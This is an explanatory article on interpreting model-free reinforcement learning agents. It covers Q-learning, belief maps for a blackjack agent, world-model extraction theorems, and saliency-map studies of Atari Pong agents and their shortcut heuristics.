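# Interpreting Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Policies and the Heuristics They Learn

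## How model-free reinforcement learning works and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Engineers have used it to train programs that play video games, steer simulated robots and answer questions in plain language. In model-free reinforcement learning, the agent learns without any component designed to predict how its actions will affect the world. Training produces a table of numbers or a neural network, which encodes the rules of thumb the agent acts on. Nobody wrote these rules down, and they cannot be inferred from a good score. Research on interpreting such agents tries to recover them, chiefly because agents with different rules can earn the same score in training but behave differently when conditions change.

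### States, rewards and values

An agent starts in cell A of a corridor with three cells, A, B and C, from left to right. It can move left or right. Moving right from C takes it out through an exit and returns 10, while every other move returns 0. The cell the agent occupies is the *state*, a move is an *action*, and the number returned after each move is the *reward*. A *policy* is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action, such as "always go right", or into probabilities over actions, such as "go right nine times out of ten".

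Comparing policies requires a measure of success over the long run. The usual one is the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, in which each step of delay shrinks a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that always goes right has a return of 10 from C, 9 from B and 8.1 from A. Discounting makes a near exit worth more than a distant one, and it keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. If γ were 0, only the next reward would count, and the agent would have no reason to prefer right over left in A or B.

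The *Q-value* of an action, Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy needs nothing else to act well. In each state, it takes the action with the largest Q-value.

### The Q-learning update

At the start the agent has no such numbers. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, builds them up from experience. Each time the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in a new state s′, it revises a single entry:

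Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a))

The expression r + γ max Q(s′,a′) is a new estimate of the move's value. It adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the best action a′ in the new state, according to the agent's current estimates. Subtracting the old entry Q(s,a) gives the error, and the learning rate α sets what fraction of that error the agent corrects in each update. With α = 0.5, the entry moves halfway towards the new estimate.

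Suppose all entries start at zero and the agent always moves right. On the first run, the moves from A and B give no reward and lead to cells whose entries are still zero, so the entries for A and B stay at zero. The move from C gives a reward of 10, so C's entry rises to 0.5 × 10 = 5. On the second run, the move from B leads to a cell with a value of 5, so B's entry becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25, while C's entry rises to 7.5. A's entry first changes on the third run, when it becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 2.25, or about 1.01.

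| After run | Right from A | Right from B | Right from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| In the limit | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

The agent can get out of the corridor using only the finished table, but the table doesn't record that there is an exit, that C lies beyond B, or that the reward comes at the end. A's entry would also be 8.1 if moving right gave an immediate reward of 8.1, or a one-in-ten chance of a reward of 81. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) call the Q-value a bottleneck for this reason and prove that the outcomes behind it cannot in general be recovered afterwards.

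The entries for moving left are also uninformative. They are still zero because the agent never tried going left. The true value of moving left from C under the best policy is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, since the move only adds a detour. A zero in the table can therefore mean either that the agent never tried an action or that the action is worthless. To address this, practical versions of Q-learning make the agent take a random action occasionally. In a finite environment, if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks suitably, the table converges to the correct values.

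### From a table to a network

A table needs a separate entry for every combination of state and action, so it can't be used for anything like a video game. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced the table with a neural network, which they called a deep Q-network, or DQN. The network receives the last four frames of the game, converted to greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Two convolutional layers slide small learned filters across the frames to detect local patterns. These feed a layer of 256 units, and the final layer outputs one number for each available action. Training adjusts the network's weights to move the output for the action taken closer to r + γ max Q(s′,a′), the same target as in the corridor example.

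This kind of learning is prone to instability because successive frames look alike and the agent's behaviour determines what data it collects next. Mnih and colleagues stored the most recent million frames of experience and trained on random samples of them. A later version, which learned 49 games, also computed its targets with a copy of the network that was updated only periodically. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this keeps the target from shifting every time the weights change. The 2013 agent, which had no game-specific information built in, outperformed all earlier learning methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three.

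Mnih and colleagues call their algorithm model-free because it learns from samples of the game without estimating how the game works. They also discarded the size of rewards during training, turning all positive rewards into 1 and all negative ones into −1 so that they could use the same settings on every game. They acknowledged that the agent could then not distinguish a large gain from a small one.

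Replacing the table with a network also changes what there is to interpret. Updating the entry for C in a table changes no other entry, but a network uses the same weights for every state, so an update made on one screen also shifts the values of similar screens. This lets a DQN play from positions it has never encountered. Its behaviour there depends on the features the network has learned, because they determine which screens count as similar.

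### Adjusting the policy directly

Many of the agents that researchers have since analyzed were trained with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the action probabilities directly instead of learning a Q-value for each action. The agent plays for a while, and training then makes each action it took more or less likely in proportion to the action's *advantage*, meaning how much better or worse it turned out than the agent's usual result from that state. Most current methods learn a second function, the *critic*, to estimate this usual result as V(s), the expected return from state s. The policy is then called the *actor*, and the combination is an actor-critic method.

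In the corridor, suppose the critic currently estimates the value of C as 6 and the value of B as 5. Moving right from C earns a reward of 10, so its advantage is 10 − 6 = 4 and its probability rises. Moving left earns no reward and leads to B, so its advantage is 0.9 × 5 − 6 = −1.5 and its probability falls.

A single batch of lucky or unlucky experience can push such probabilities too far. The best-known remedy is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO takes the ratio of each action's new probability to its probability before the update, and removes any incentive to move that ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, with ε typically 0.2. For example, if the agent used to go right half the time, the objective offers no further gain for raising that probability above 0.6 when going right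 proved good, or for lowering it below 0.4 when it proved bad. This limit is called clipping. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it, which is worse than acting at random.

Learning from pixels also takes a great deal of experience. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) split the work between many actors, which play the game and send back what happened, and a central learner, which updates the policy and the critic. By the time a batch of experience arrives, the learner's policy usually differs from the one that produced it. A correction called V-trace compensates for this difference. It weights each step by how likely the learner's current policy is to take the recorded action, relative to the policy that took it, and caps that weight so that rare actions do not dominate.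 The system processed 250,000 frames per second, more than thirty times as many as the single-machine version of an earlier actor-critic method. The larger of its two networks had 15 convolutional layers. Later researchers often borrowed that network and trained it with PPO, so "IMPALA" may refer to either the training system or the architecture.

PPO and IMPALA are model-free in the same sense as Q-learning. The critic predicts future reward, and no part of the system is trained to predict the next screen. After training, the agent no longer needs the critic, since the actor alone selects the actions.

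### What a model-based agent has instead

A model-based agent has a predictor of what its actions lead to, which it either was given or learned. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), a learned predictor generally has two parts. A representation model compresses each observation into an internal state, and a dynamics model predicts how that state changes under a given action. The agent can then try out actions in simulation before taking them, or train its policy on simulated experience. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) states that such agents can learn from less experience but need accurate predictions, which are hard to obtain in complex environments.

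Model-free and model-based agents differ in how quickly they adjust to a change. Suppose the exit in the corridor stops giving a reward after the Q-values for A, B and C have settled at 8.1, 9 and 10. If the model-free agent keeps going right, the entry for C drops to 5 on the next run, the entry for B begins to fall on the second run, and the entry for A on the third. A model-based agent would store that going right leads from A to B and from B to C, and that going right from C gives a reward of 10. It could correct that reward after a single visit to C and then recompute the value of every cell at once.

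Animal psychologists make a similar distinction between habits and goal-directed behaviour. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, took the lever away, and then gave some of the rats free pellets followed by a drug that made them ill. When the lever returned, it no longer delivered food. These rats pressed it less than the others from the start, although none had ever fallen ill after pressing it. Adams later found that rats with five times as much practice kept pressing even after the pellets had been paired with illness. The rats with less practice and those with more had both pressed reliably during training, and the difference in what they had learned appeared only when the pellets became less valuable to them.

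Researchers can also compare a predictor's forecasts with what actually happens and see where the agent's model of the world is wrong. The predictor's inner workings may still take some effort to interpret, since a learned predictor is itself a neural network. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) examined two of them, IRIS and DIAMOND, on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. It found that both encode the state of the game in a nearly linear form, and interventions on the encoding confirmed that the predictors use it. With a model-free agent, researchers do not know in advance whether it contains a predictor at all.

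### Heuristics and shortcuts

A model-free agent learns *heuristics*, which are rules it uses to choose an action from a cue without working out the consequences. It learns them because responding to the cue that way led to reward in training. For example, "in C, go right" is a heuristic that works as long as the corridor stays the same. A *shortcut* is a heuristic that relies on a cue that correlates with success in training but is not what the task is about.

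If the agent sees the corridor through a camera and a green lamp always hangs beside the exit, a network could learn to head for either the exit or the lamp. Both rules produce the same moves in training, and therefore the same rewards. More generally, if two policies choose the same actions with the same probabilities in every state that training visits, they earn the same expected return, and no reward computed on those states can favour one over the other. Which rule the network learns then depends on factors such as its architecture, its initial weights and how easy each cue is to detect, and a bright lamp may well be easier to detect than a door. The two rules produce different moves only if the lamp is moved away from the exit.

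So reward can separate a cause from something that usually accompanies it if training includes cases where one appears without the other. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) describe an apparent example in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*. They trained a PPO agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and it gains or loses 0.1 as its health goes up or down. One of the hardest achievements is collecting a diamond, which requires an iron pickaxe. An agent can come across diamonds long before it has the pickaxe, so during training it often sees diamonds it can't yet collect.

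To test what the critic had learned, the researchers made four variants of each recorded game state, with and without a diamond and with and without an iron pickaxe, and left everything else unchanged. They excluded states in which the agent could have crafted the pickaxe immediately. The critic gave its highest value to the variant with both items in 95.61% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from a random ranking, so it had evidently learned more than that diamonds are good. In the equivalent test with iron and a stone pickaxe, the figure was 87.67%.

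The same critic also relied on a cruder cue, the displayed inventory of the agent's tools and materials. Its estimates started high in each episode and fell towards zero as the agent collected achievements, as they should, because each achievement earns a reward only once. But the agent has no memory, so the critic had to judge the game's progress from the current view. To test whether it was using the inventory, Naderi and colleagues swapped inventories between early and late game states. In 89.1% of pairs, the late inventory lowered the value of both the early and the late scene. A full inventory normally does mean that few rewards remain, so the heuristic works well in ordinary play. However, it would mislead the critic if an agent started the game with a full set of tools and no achievements.

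Strange behaviour can also come from a badly designed reward rather than a misleading cue. In 69.0% of 10,000 recorded episodes, the same agent ended the game by walking into lava. Naderi and colleagues trace this to the scoring, in which death in lava carried no penalty, whereas starving reduced the reward by 0.1 for each lost unit of health. Just before entering the lava, the agent was almost always short of food, water or energy. When they added a penalty of 2 for dying, the behaviour disappeared, and the agent collected diamonds more often. On this account, the policy had responded correctly to the reward it was given. The account may not cover every case, though, since the critic's estimate was negative in only 71.84% of the states just before the lava, and in many of these episodes the agent had yet to collect a diamond, which was worth a full point.

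### The training method and what the network comes to represent

Naderi and colleagues conclude that their critic contains an implicit world model. Whether it does depends on how strictly one defines the term. The critic's values reflect the game's rule that diamonds require iron pickaxes, but a network could produce the same ranking by responding to the combination of the two items, without representing what happens after the agent swings the pickaxe. The actor chooses the agent's actions, and it may not encode the same rule. Still, the experiment illustrates why the label "model-free" should be read as a description of the training, which did not require the system to predict the next state, rather than of the finished network. Training may produce a network that predicts the next state anyway if doing so helps it earn reward, and there is evidence that one agent trained this way on the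 puzzle game Sokoban learned to plan.

Views on how far this goes have long differed. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise from constant interaction with it, with no internal representation needed. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, give a mathematical argument in the opposite direction. They consider an agent that accepts goals as instructions, such as "reach this state, then that one", and they call the number of steps in the sequence the goal's depth. Suppose that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable. Then its choices alone determine an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

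|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

To extract probabilities from an agent, the method offers it a choice between two incompatible goals and records which one it pursues. A competent agent picks the more likely one, so enough of these choices give an estimate of the probabilities. For an outcome with a true probability of one half and an agent that performs optimally, the error is at most 0.1 at depth 51 and at most 0.05 at depth 201. The proof makes no assumption about how the agent was trained, so it also covers model-free agents. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents with a narrower range of goals.

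The theorem concerns agents that are competent across many goals, but most interpretability studies examine agents that learned a single video game, pursue one reward and accept no instructions. Richens and colleagues also prove that no world model can be extracted from agents that are optimal only for the immediate results of their actions. Even where the theorem applies, it establishes only that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model, and doesn't show that the network contains a predictor and uses it before acting. An agent that plays one game well may therefore have a world model, a collection of heuristics or a mixture of the two, and researchers have to examine the agent to find out which.

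### Tools for looking inside

The most widely used tool is the *saliency map*, a picture of which parts of the input most affect the network's output. Yau and colleagues describe making one either by altering parts of the input and recording how the output changes, or by computing the derivative of the output with respect to each input. A saliency map can show that an agent's choice depends on a particular object on the screen, but not how the agent interprets that object.

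Researchers use *linear probes* to look for a specific concept inside a network, such as the position of a ball. They train a simple linear classifier to read the concept from the network's activations, which are the numbers its units produce as it processes an input. Such probes have recovered the state of the board from a network that had only learned to predict legal moves in Othello. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it.

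*Activation interventions* address that gap. The researcher changes some of the network's internal values while it runs, for instance so that they encode a ball on the left when it is on the right, and observes whether the agent acts as if the ball were on the left. If it does, those values help cause the behaviour. *Ablation* is the crudest version. The researcher removes a component or sets it to a neutral value, then checks what the agent can no longer do. The result can mislead, because removing a component can also damage behaviour by giving the rest of the network inputs it never received in training.

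*Distillation* replaces the network with a simpler policy that is easier to read, such as a decision tree, fitted to imitate recordings of what the agent does in many situations. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2025) reviews more than 250 papers and finds that, in much of this work, larger trees copy the agent more faithfully but are harder to understand. Even a faithful copy may act differently from the agent in situations that weren't recorded.

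*Tests in altered environments* require no access to the network. The researcher separates two things that always appeared together in training, for example by moving the lamp away from the exit, and watches which one the agent follows. The edited game states in Crafter test a critic's estimates in the same way. Such tests provide the most direct evidence of how an agent will behave when conditions change, but only for the changes researchers thought to try.

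## A blackjack agent whose values hide the expected outcome

Researchers use saliency maps and probes to find out which features of the present situation lead an agent to act. People more often explain each other's behaviour by what someone was trying to achieve. Yau and colleagues cite an estimate from psychology that about 70% of everyday explanations take this form, and they look for an equivalent in Q-learning by asking what future an agent expects when it prefers one action to another. The expected future here means only the states whose rewards went into the Q-value.

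### Two futures with the same value

To prove that a trained agent's values can't always be used to recover this future, Yau and colleagues use a chain of two decisions without discounting. The agent first goes up or down, which earns nothing. It then earns 2 for moving in the same direction again, or 1 for switching. Both opening moves therefore have a Q-value of 2, and someone who sees only that number can't tell whether the agent is heading for the top of the chain or the bottom. The theorem generalises this result to any environment with more than one optimal policy, where no method can be relied on to recover the expected future after training.

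This claim is narrower than it sounds, because it depends on a tie and on reading values in isolation. The Q-table gives 2 for up and 1 for down in the upper state, and the reverse in the lower one. A researcher who has the whole table and knows where each move leads can trace both futures to the end. Only the opening move remains unknown, and the agent chooses it arbitrarily, so there is no hidden expectation for the explanation to miss.

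Exact ties are also rare among all possible environments, though they do occur in the ones people design. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) proves that environments with more than one optimal policy for discounted reward have measure zero, so a tie would have zero probability if all the transition probabilities were picked at random. People don't design environments that way, and a grid usually has several equally short routes between two squares. Yau and colleagues found a tie in one of their experiments.

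Even without ties, tracing a Q-table through the real environment shows what will happen to the agent, but this matches the outcomes its values are based on only if the table is accurate. After poor training, a researcher may find that a value is too low but be unable to tell why. For example, a blackjack agent could undervalue drawing a card because its estimate gives too much weight to going over 21 or to the dealer winning afterwards, and both errors can produce the same number.

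### Recording expected visits during training

The remedy that Yau and colleagues propose is to store the missing information while the agent learns. Alongside the Q-table they keep a *belief map*, H. For each state and action, H(s,a) lists how often the agent expects to visit every state-action pair from then on, with later visits discounted. Whenever the agent updates a Q-value, it also updates the corresponding part of the map:

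H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α(1ₛₐ + γH(s′,a*) − H(s,a))

Here 1ₛₐ is a map with a 1 for the state-action pair the agent has just visited and 0 everywhere else, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the new state s′. This is the Q-learning update with 1ₛₐ in place of the reward.

Suppose the agent in the previous section's three-cell corridor always moves right and treats right as the best action when values are tied. The map for moving right from A then develops as follows.

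| After run | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C | Visits to C × 10 | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.225 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.45 | 0.101 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| In the limit | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

Only the move from C earns a reward, so multiplying the expected visits to C by 10 gives the Q-value. In general, if R lists the reward for every state-action pair, then H·R = Q, where the dot means multiplying each pair's expected visits by its reward and adding the results. Different maps can also produce the same Q-value. If moving right from A gave a reward of 8.1 immediately and ended the episode, the Q-value would still be 8.1, but the map would contain one visit to A and none to C.

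The equality holds throughout training, even while the values are still wrong. The proof is by induction. Both tables start at zero, so they agree initially. Each update moves both by the same fraction α towards matching targets, because the visit just made has reward r and, since the tables agreed before the update, the rewards of the visits expected from s′ add up to Q(s′,a*). The tables therefore agree after the update too. The proof requires the reward to be a fixed function of the state and action. If H starts from random numbers, the equality can fail at first, although H still converges to the true expected visits.

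The drawback of this method is its memory use. A Q-table with N entries needs a map with N² entries, since each state-action pair gets its own list of all the others. The taxi task below has 500 states and 6 actions, so its map holds nine million numbers.

### Blackjack, cart-pole and taxi

In blackjack, a player draws cards to get closer to 21 than the dealer, and loses immediately by going over 21 ("going bust"). Yau and colleagues used a simplified version with an endless supply of cards and only two moves, hit (draw a card) and stick (stop). Because the outcome of a hand is random, they added four end states so that each state had a fixed reward. One was for going bust, and the others were for winning, tying or losing after sticking. They trained the agent on 500,000 hands.

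Its belief maps look like sensible play. When the agent has a total of 10 against a dealer's 7, the map for hitting shows it continuing to draw until it reaches a high total. The map peaks at 20, as expected, since the ten, jack, queen and king all count as 10.

They then compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed store of past experience. For a hand of 7 against a dealer's 5, the second agent's belief map gave too much weight to going bust after a hit. No single card can take a hand of 7 past 21, so these expected busts must come from later draws. The agent stuck too early. This would be visible in its play, and its Q-values would show that it rated hitting too low, but the belief map also shows which outcome was responsible. A likely cause is that the stored hands contained more busts than a fair sample would, and the agent never played new hands to correct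 for this. The maps cover only individual hands, so they illustrate a diagnosis but don't measure how often the method gets one right.

The second task was cart-pole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. The cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and speed all vary continuously, so for the tabular agent the researchers sorted them into 162 combinations of ranges. The resulting belief map was more spread out than the path the agent followed. Yau and colleagues think this is because the agent sees only the ranges. Many exact positions look identical to it, so its values average over all the paths that start from them, even though the physics is deterministic and a run from any one exact position always follows the same path.

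In the third task, a taxi must find a passenger on a grid and drive them to their destination. At the start of a trip, the map overlays several routes, including the way to the passenger and the way back. As the trip proceeds, only the shortest path remains. Subtracting the map for the second-best action from the map for the best one shows how the agent expects their outcomes to differ. In one state, the two maps showed different routes with equal value, a practical example of the tie in the theorem. In another, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck where it was.

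### Neural networks and the successor representation

For agents that use a deep Q-network, Yau and colleagues train a second network to output the belief map, but the guarantee no longer holds. They point out that networks start with random weights, so the proof fails at its first step. The inductive step would also fail, because each update changes a network's outputs for many states at once, and the two networks may not change in matching ways. The cart-pole belief network was also much larger than the Q-network it was meant to explain. If both networks train well, their outputs should end up roughly consistent. Until then, the belief network may describe a future that played no part in the Q-values, and the researchers warn that someone could "correct" an agent for an intention it never had.

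The method also suits only small problems with states that people can picture. For larger problems, Yau and colleagues suggest predicting encounters with human concepts instead of visits to states. An explanation of a chess move could then mention a pinned knight expected later in the game.

The belief map closely resembles the older *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. This is also a table of discounted expected visits to future states, but its purpose is to help an agent learn. Because it keeps visits and rewards separate, the agent can recompute its values as soon as the rewards change. If the reward at the corridor's exit dropped from 10 to 4, the agent could immediately update the value of moving right from A to 0.81 × 4 = 3.24, without the further runs that Q-learning would need. But if someone built a wall between B and C, the expected visits would be out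 of date and the agent would need new experience. The successor representation therefore lies between model-free and model-based learning, because it predicts which states the agent will visit under its current policy but doesn't store what each move does.

To explain an agent's decisions, a belief map should match its Q-values, including their errors, whereas a successor representation should match the visits that will really occur. Yau and colleagues therefore update the belief map alongside the Q-values. A researcher could fit a successor representation to a trained blackjack agent by letting it play more hands, but this would reveal how often the agent really goes bust, not the inflated rate that made it cautious.

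### Simulating the agent forward

A researcher with a simulator can run the agent instead of using the map. *SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) turns this into an explanation method called SPOT. Starting from the current state, SPOT draws 100 actions from the agent's policy, groups identical ones, and simulates each distinct action to get the state it leads to. It repeats this from each new state, three levels deep. This produces a tree of possible futures, labelled with how often the policy chose each branch and with rewards and value estimates. SPOT is applied after training and works with any agent that has a finite set of actions, since Q-values can be converted into probabilities.

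They tested it on a PPO agent that controls the traffic lights at a simulated crossroads, choosing one of four light settings every five seconds. Ten minutes into the simulation, they placed a stationary vehicle on one approach, too far back for the sensors to detect the queue behind it, so the agent's observations continued to show light traffic. Ten seconds later, the tree indicated that a different setting would lead to less waiting, and the system advised the human operator to intervene. SHAP, which scores how much each input contributed to a single decision, showed only which readings lay behind the agent's choice. Later in the blockage, SPOT advised trusting the agent.

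These are two decisions from one scenario, and Gozlan and Goldman do not report whether following the advice shortened the queues or how often it would raise a false alarm. The simulator could show the effects of the blockage only because it included the stationary vehicle. An operator whose simulator did not include the breakdown would get a tree in which traffic flowed normally.

SPOT's formal guarantees concern the policy's action probabilities. As the number of samples grows, the most frequently drawn action becomes almost certain to be the policy's most probable one. When the policy gives k actions nearly equal probability, the chance that the most frequently drawn action is not the most probable one approaches (k − 1)/k, or 75% with four light settings. Neither result covers the accuracy of the simulated futures. The algorithm simulates each distinct action only once per state, so in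 blackjack a branch for hitting would contain one randomly drawn card and would not show the odds of going bust. More simulations would show those odds, but they would still show what happens with real cards rather than what the agent expects.

A good simulator is therefore the better choice for predicting what an agent will do next, while a belief map is more useful for finding out why the agent came to undervalue something. Yau and colleagues list several reasons why forward simulation and belief maps may give different results: randomness in the environment, differences between training and use, systematic errors in the learning method, and the way stored experience is replayed.

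### Recovering a world model from many goals

Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of an agent competent at enough goals determine the environment's transition probabilities. This seems to conflict with the proof that nobody can, in general, recover an agent's expected future after training.

Blackjack shows how the extraction works. With an endless supply of cards, drawing on a hard 16 (a hand with no ace counted as 11) goes bust with any card from six to king, which is 8 of the 13 ranks, or a probability of about 0.62. A researcher offers a choice of two goals to an agent that follows instructions and can play as many hands as it likes. Both goals require it to draw on 16 ten times, but the first requires it to go bust at most k times and the second more than k times. The agent commits to one goal with its first move. The second goal is more likely to succeed when k is 5 (67%),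 and the first when k is 6 (58%). An optimal agent therefore switches to the first goal when k reaches 6, and dividing 6 by the ten draws gives an estimate of 0.6 for the probability of going bust. Any true probability between about 0.55 and 0.64 would produce the same switch, and more draws narrow this range. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome yields the whole transition model.

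*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* shows that simpler questions are enough to estimate the probability of going bust. The researcher can have the agent choose between attempting to go bust several times in a row and attempting to survive several times in a row. An optimal agent would attempt three busts rather than two survivals, but would choose two survivals over four busts. Those two choices place the probability of going bust between 0.57 and 0.62.

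The same work extends the result to agents that act randomly, provided they achieve more than half of the best possible success rate. An agent that chose between the two goals by tossing a coin would always achieve at least half, and its choices would reveal nothing. More oddly, the result also extends to agents that see only part of their environment, even if every state looks the same to them, because the goals still refer to the true states. With no time limit, such an agent can fulfil the goals by wandering at random, possibly without noticing that it has succeeded, so only its first choice requires any knowledge. If the goals referred to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent might not need to know the transition probabilities.

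In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) study memoryless agents, which choose actions from the current state and goal alone. They prove that unless such an agent is optimal, no fixed limit on its failure rate can hold for goals of every depth. This is compatible with the proof by Richens and colleagues, which needs competence only up to a given depth and on a limited set of goals. But the result led Lu and colleagues to certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. If the agent makes no mistakes on the relevant goals, ten attempts determine a transition's probability to within 1/22 (about 0.045), however badly the agent does elsewhere. The procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent against a known environment but can't be used to learn about an unknown one.

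Richens and colleagues tested the extraction procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For agents trained on 500 steps of experience, the recovered probabilities were off by 0.155 on average at the greatest goal depths. With 10,000 steps, the average error fell to 0.031. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals. However, each agent was model-based, meaning it learned a transition model and planned with it. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from choices alone, but it doesn't show how often model-free training produces a policy that contains one.

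The two theorems are compatible because they start from different evidence. Yau and colleagues consider an agent with a single reward, and the best policy for one reward reveals little about the environment. "Always go right" is the best policy in the corridor whether each move succeeds every time or only half the time. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* shows that, if all transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand, an optimal policy for one reward contains n log₂ m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions, just enough to specify one action in each state. For 500 states and 6 actions, that is about 1,290 bits, whereas specifying even one transition probability exactly can take infinitely many. An agent's behaviour under each additional goal gives more evidence about the same environment. Richens and colleagues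 note a parallel in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers infer an agent's reward from its behaviour and can determine it fully only by observing the agent in several environments. The blackjack agent accepts no instructions, so researchers cannot give it a further goal, such as betting on how often it would go bust.

Even if someone could, the standard theorem would not recover the mistaken expectation that made the badly trained agent cautious. Suppose an agent that accepts goals acts as if drawing on 16 went bust 80% of the time. It would switch goals at k = 8 instead of k = 6. At k = 7, it would pursue more than seven busts and succeed 19% of the time, when pursuing seven or fewer would succeed 81% of the time. Under the theorem, this error counts as incompetence and widens the margin of error around the true value of 0.62. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that would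 return the agent's own figure of 0.8, but it assumes that the agent has a world model and acts almost optimally under that model, which researchers cannot take for granted with a model-free agent.

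## The Pong agent that reads its opponent's paddle

The blackjack game has few enough states for researchers to examine each one. When an agent learns from screen images, they must first work out which on-screen objects it responds to. They can easily get this wrong, for example in Pong, an early Atari video game modelled on table tennis.

In Pong, two players slide paddles up and down on opposite sides of the screen and try to hit a ball past each other. The first to score 21 points wins. Researchers report the agent's points minus its opponent's, so results range from −21 to 21. The agent controls the right paddle, and a short script moves the left one up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it.

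Pong's scripted opponent keeps its paddle almost level with the ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, let an agent make random moves for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The correlation between the two heights was 0.996, out of a maximum of 1. An agent can therefore return the ball by lining up its own paddle with the opponent's, and earn about as much reward as it would by watching the ball. This rule may even be easier to learn, since the ball is small and flickers on the screen.

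The scripted opponent still loses points because it follows the ball with a slight delay. If the agent hits the ball with the outer three pixels of its 16-pixel paddle, the ball leaves at a steep angle and the opponent often can't keep up.

### The kill shot

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) trained an actor-critic agent on 40 million frames of Pong. It beat the scripted opponent over 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" the opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, the researchers thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top.

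They then made saliency maps. For a given point on the screen, they blurred a small patch around it in the current frame and measured how much the actor's output changed:

S = ½‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here I is the original frame, I′ is the blurred one, and π is the network's scores for the available actions, before it converts them into probabilities. If the patch contains the ball, for example, the blur removes some information about the ball's position. A large S means that losing this information changed the scores considerably. Repeating the measurement every five pixels produces the map.

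The maps didn't fit the idea of luring. As the ball approached, the agent's choice depended mostly on its own paddle, and blurring the ball made almost no difference. After the kill shot, only the ball affected its choice. Greydanus and colleagues attribute this to the ball and the opponent moving deterministically, so the agent hardly needs to watch them. They conclude that the agent overfitted to this one opponent by learning a precise series of actions that beat it.

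That may be right, but the maps don't establish it. The network had a memory and the blur affected only the current frame, so the agent could have worked out the ball's path from earlier frames. Blurring the ball would then have little effect even if the agent depended on it. A match against a different opponent would have tested for overfitting directly, but the researchers didn't run one.

The method did succeed in a case where the researchers knew the answer. They added marks to the top of each frame that encoded the move a strong agent would make, and trained networks to imitate that agent. Control networks saw random marks instead. Both kinds played at or above human level and looked alike, but their saliency maps were clearly different. When 31 students watched videos of one network of each kind playing another game, Breakout, 35.5% judged the control network to have the more robust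 strategy, and this rose to 58.1% after they saw the saliency maps.

The marks had no legitimate use in the game, so a bright spot there clearly indicated a problem. A bright spot on the opponent's paddle in Pong is harder to interpret, because a good player would also look there before aiming.

### Turning a saliency map into a testable claim

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed how researchers had used saliency maps to explain reinforcement learning agents, and found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty of these proposed an explanation for the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further evidence. Some were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

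Atrey and colleagues identify two gaps between a saliency map and an explanation. First, blurring or masking produces images that the game would never show, and a network may respond to them oddly. Second, the map marks pixels, whereas the explanations refer to concepts such as aiming, which the observer supplies.

They propose stating what the map seems to show as a hypothesis with three parts: which objects are salient, what the agent has learned to represent, and what behaviour results. They then test the hypothesis by changing the state of the game instead of the pixels. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of several Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object. If the hypothesis is correct, the saliency should follow the object when it moves.

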